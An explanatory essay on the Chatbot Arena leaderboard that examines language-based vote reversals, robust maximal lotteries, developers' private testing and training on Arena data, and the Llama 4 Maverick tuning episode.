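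Language is the only voter characteristic researchers can study in Arena's 2025 data, and it is the language of the prompt, not necessarily the voter's own. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared votes from April to July 2025 in the four most common languages. After it limited the data to 23 models, there were 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese.

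They then looked for reversals, where most voters in one language prefer model A to model B and most voters in another prefer B. They report reversal rates between 42 and 47 percent, but only for the five pairs of models with the most disagreement out of 253 possible pairs, so these rates are not typical.

The top pair was Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Opus won in English, while Flash won in Chinese, Polish and Russian. English accounted for 54 of the pair's 86 comparisons, or 63 percent. If we draw two votes at random, the chance that they come from languages on opposite sides is:

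2 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 47%

This matches the published rate, and the same calculation reproduces the other four. The highest possible rate is 50 percent. The rate depends on how many votes come from languages on each side, and a narrow majority counts as much as a large one.

The majorities were also based on very few votes. For Opus and Flash, there were 5 comparisons in Chinese, 10 in Russian and 17 in Polish. If two models were equally good in all four languages, English voters would favor one model and voters in the other three languages would all favor the other about one time in eight by chance. With 253 pairs to choose from, several striking reversals would appear even if language made no difference.

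Some of the reversals may still be real, but they wouldn't necessarily show that voters have different tastes. Polish voters might prefer a model because it writes better Polish. An English-speaking voter who also knew Polish might choose the same answers.

### A voting rule that doesn't average

Khalaf and colleagues propose replacing the ranking with a "maximal lottery", a method from voting theory. It gives each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn with those probabilities would win at least half the time on average against any single rival.

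If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 80 percent of the votes, Arena's formula would give all three models the same score and wrongly predict that every match is even. A maximal lottery would pick each model with a probability of one third. A model picked this way would win half the time on average against A, because it would win 50 percent of the time if it were A, 20 percent if it were B and 80 percent if it were C.

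If one model beats all the others, it gets the whole probability. When Khalaf and colleagues combined the Arena votes from the four languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all the others. This supports its first place without relying on the assumptions behind Arena scores.

However, an ordinary maximal lottery still combines everyone's votes, so a large group can outweigh a small one. Khalaf and colleagues therefore developed a "robust lottery", which looks at the groups separately:

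robust lottery = the mix of models with the highest win rate in its worst case, over all groups and all rivals

They can also limit how much the mix of groups may change. At a setting of 0, the languages keep their current shares. At 0.2, up to a fifth of the total weight can move between languages. At 1, any mix is possible, so the lottery is chosen to perform as well as possible in the language where it performs worst.

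At that last setting, the lottery divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes the researchers held back for testing, robust lotteries did better in the weakest languages and slightly worse in the strongest.

Gemini 2.5 Pro must therefore have lost to at least one rival in at least one language. In English, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini narrowly beat it over 115 comparisons. With so few votes, that could easily be luck, so it isn't strong evidence that English speakers preferred o4-mini.

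The method is most useful to someone who has to choose models without knowing who will use them. A company that knows its customers write in Polish can look at the Polish votes directly. The robust lottery protects only the groups that researchers can identify, so it can't protect people with no interest in AI if nothing in the data shows which votes are theirs.

### Large gaps and near-ties

Arena has advantages over studies that recruit participants. Its text leaderboard had more than nine million votes in November 2026, while HUMAINE had about 24,000 comparisons and couldn't separate many of its models. Arena's voters write in more than 100 languages, whereas PRISM recruited only English speakers and HUMAINE covered only two countries. Arena also hides the models' names, and its visitors ask questions without being paid.

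Large gaps on Arena would probably survive a change of voters. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon would have been expected to win about 78 percent of decisive votes against Granite 4.1 8B. If a new group of people cast half of all the votes on this pair, they would have to prefer Granite 78 percent of the time to bring the two models level. Nothing in HUMAINE or PRISM suggests that ordinary people's preferences are that opposed to enthusiasts'.

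A small gap could close even if new voters' tastes differed only slightly. Carbon would be expected to win only 51 percent of decisive votes against second-placed Gemini 4 Argon, so newcomers who chose Argon 51 percent of the time would be enough to erase Carbon's lead.

Many of the comparisons that attract attention are close. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena in March 2026. The first would be expected to win only about 53 percent of decisive votes against the fourth. Anthropic led DeepSeek by 79 points, which implies winning about 61 percent of decisive votes. Reversing that lead would take a much larger difference in voters' tastes than reordering the first four models.

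## Do developers fit their models to these voters?

Developers use Arena's prompts and votes to choose and train their models, so its voters can influence chatbots used by people who have never heard of the site. It is less clear how much this improves models in general and how much it only makes them better at pleasing Arena's voters.

In 2025, LMArena told new visitors that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained, which ones get released". The company has a commercial reason to emphasise this, but papers by developers and one well-documented case support at least part of the claim.

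### How developers test unreleased models

By April 2025, LMArena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. Under Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, an unreleased model appears in battles under a codename. It stays until it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, or until its developer withdraws it. Arena then shares the results privately with the developer. A company can test several versions of a model if Arena has room. The policy reserves at least 20 percent of battles for pairs of public models, so up to 80 percent could include an unreleased one.

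Arena also gives developers conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. Under an earlier policy, LMArena offered them samples of up to 20 percent of the votes. The 2026 policy specifies no percentage.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers also receives every prompt that Arena sends to the model. The developer can learn from these prompts what Arena's users ask, but not which answers won.

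Companies have also been able to buy this kind of information since September 2025, when LMArena's *AI Evaluations* announced a service that includes detailed analysis and representative samples of feedback. It promised that paying customers' models would get no preferential treatment. According to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, the price depends on the number of battles, votes and prompts. A company with more money can therefore learn more about Arena's voters, even if its models get no preferential treatment.

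### Who gets the most data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated each company's share of Arena's data from how often its models appeared in battles. OpenAI received 20.4 percent and Google 19.2 percent. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. Eight of the study's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

In *Our response*, Arena objected that the study put open models at only 8.8 percent, when the official figure was 40.9 percent. The dispute is mostly about definitions. The published study gives 8.9 percent for models it classes as fully open-source, and 38.6 percent when open-weight models are included.

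Developers that test more versions collect more data. When Cohere went from one test version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Between January and March 2025, the study found 27 unreleased versions from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Arena replied that any developer can submit as many versions as testing capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they build more models. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This answers the charge of favouritism fairly well, but the largest companies can still get the most data even when the same rule applies to everyone.

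Developers can learn what people tend to ask and which answers they like, although LMArena has argued that no one can prepare a model for its prompts because most of them are new. Some prompts also repeat. Of those Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent reappeared word for word in January.

### Choosing the version that voters prefer

A company that tests several versions and releases the one with the highest score may have picked the version voters prefer or one that scored well by chance. Cohere's researchers showed the role of chance by submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, but their confidence intervals overlapped, so chance could also explain some of that gap.

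Arena replied that the advantage from luck is small and temporary. It estimated that a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also criticised a simulation in the study that showed much larger gains, correctly pointing out that they depended on how widely the researchers had assumed the versions' scores would vary.

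The company nevertheless promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The 2026 policy applies a similar "preliminary" label to any model first tested under a codename until there are "enough" new votes, but gives no number.

Collecting more votes from the same crowd reduces the effect of luck on a model's score, but the score still reflects that crowd's tastes. Suppose a company has 27 versions whose true scores with Arena's voters have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best version would be about 20 points above the average, and would keep that lead however many more votes Arena collected. Arena says that any sizeable boost must come from real improvements, and that helping developers find their best model is good. These claims hold for everyone else only if they would have picked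 the same version.

In its first public answer to the study, Arena emphasised that it publishes a score only for the version a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company can still test dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score and never reveal the rest.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest case of a developer tuning a model for people's votes is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. Meta's launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version", which took second place. The downloadable version was different, and it came 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard, according to a post from 11 April quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

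Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena's style control adjusts for length and layout, but not for emoticons or a friendly tone.

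heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled this one "experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies.

The current policy limits the leaderboard to publicly available models. A company can get a score shortly before release, but only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. These rules prevent a company from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but it can still tune a model for Arena's voters and then release it.

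The gap of thirty places shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for conversation, but not whether other people would have preferred the tuned version. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, says users were confused by the high rank because Maverick did not seem that good to them. They were using the ordinary version, so their disappointment is weak evidence about the tuned version that Arena's voters liked.

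### Training on Arena's conversations

Developers can also train on the conversations that Arena publishes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an Nvidia model whose training data included part of the April to July 2025 release. In the stage that used this data, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, judged which were better. The first model then learned to write answers that the reward model would rate highly.

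A reward model trained on Arena's votes learns to predict what Arena's voters like, including the wrong answers they sometimes choose. The voters' mix of languages also affects the model. *mR3* (2025), which describes reward models for many languages, lists the 2025 release among its training sources. That release is 10 percent Polish but only 5 percent Chinese, which reflects who visited Arena rather than how many people speak each language. The researchers combined it with other datasets, which would dilute the effect.

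Developers can also use Arena's prompts without copying its voters' preferences. Arena's voters tend to favour long answers, but Nvidia trained its model with a bonus for short answers that were still good.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much Arena data can help. Cohere's researchers trained three copies of the 7-billion-parameter model on which the company builds its Command models, all for the same number of steps. The share of Arena conversations in the training data was zero for the first copy, 30 percent for the second and 70 percent for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

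They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects unrelated to Arena.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
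| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112 percent, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains do not carry over to tasks outside Arena.

Arena objected that the experiment isn't evidence about Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test that uses a language model as its judge and no human votes. The 112 percent can't be read as a gain on the leaderboard, but ArenaHard is a reasonable guide to how models will do on Arena. Arena's own team published the test, and its rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It may be a worse guide for a model trained on Arena prompts, which could improve more on the test than it does with voters.

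The conclusion that the gains do not carry over is weaker. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a model can become much better at explaining a tax form or planning a trip without knowing more facts. To test whether the copies had improved at such tasks, the researchers would have needed open-ended prompts from outside Arena.

A model can also improve greatly on ArenaHard without Arena data. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that one Nvidia model's score rose from 69.1 to 88.1 after training with a reward model on prompts from HelpSteer2, a separate dataset. Nvidia's researchers suggest that the training helped the model better use the knowledge and skills it already had. Some of the gain in Cohere's experiment may also have come from practice at answering open-ended questions of any kind. Training on the same number of conversations from another chatbot, in place of the Arena ones, would have tested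 this.

### Separating taste from general improvement

A developer that learns from Arena could be learning its voters' tastes, practising the topics they ask about (which lean towards software), or making its model better for almost everyone. All three would raise the model's Arena score. To tell them apart, researchers could compare a model before and after tuning, using different judges and different prompts:

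| Who prefers the tuned version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Arena's voters, but not a representative sample of people shown the same answers | It learned these voters' tastes |
| Both groups on Arena's prompts, but neither on prompts from ordinary chatbot use | It learned Arena's topics |
| Both groups on both sets of prompts | It improved in general |

Real results would probably show a mixture of general improvement and fit to Arena's voters. Suppose the tuned version wins 60 percent of decisive votes against the old one on Arena, but only 52 percent when a representative sample judges the same answers. Its lead would be about 70 rating points with Arena's voters and 14 with the representative sample, so roughly 56 of the 70 points would come from tastes particular to Arena's voters. Meta's two versions of Maverick would have suited this test well, since one had been tuned for conversation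 and the other had not.

Weaker evidence comes from how models by companies that use Arena heavily perform elsewhere. Google received almost a fifth of Arena's data and tested ten unreleased versions in early 2025, more than any company but Meta. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first both on Arena and with HUMAINE's paid participants, so even if Google tuned the model for Arena's voters, that can't be the only reason for its success.
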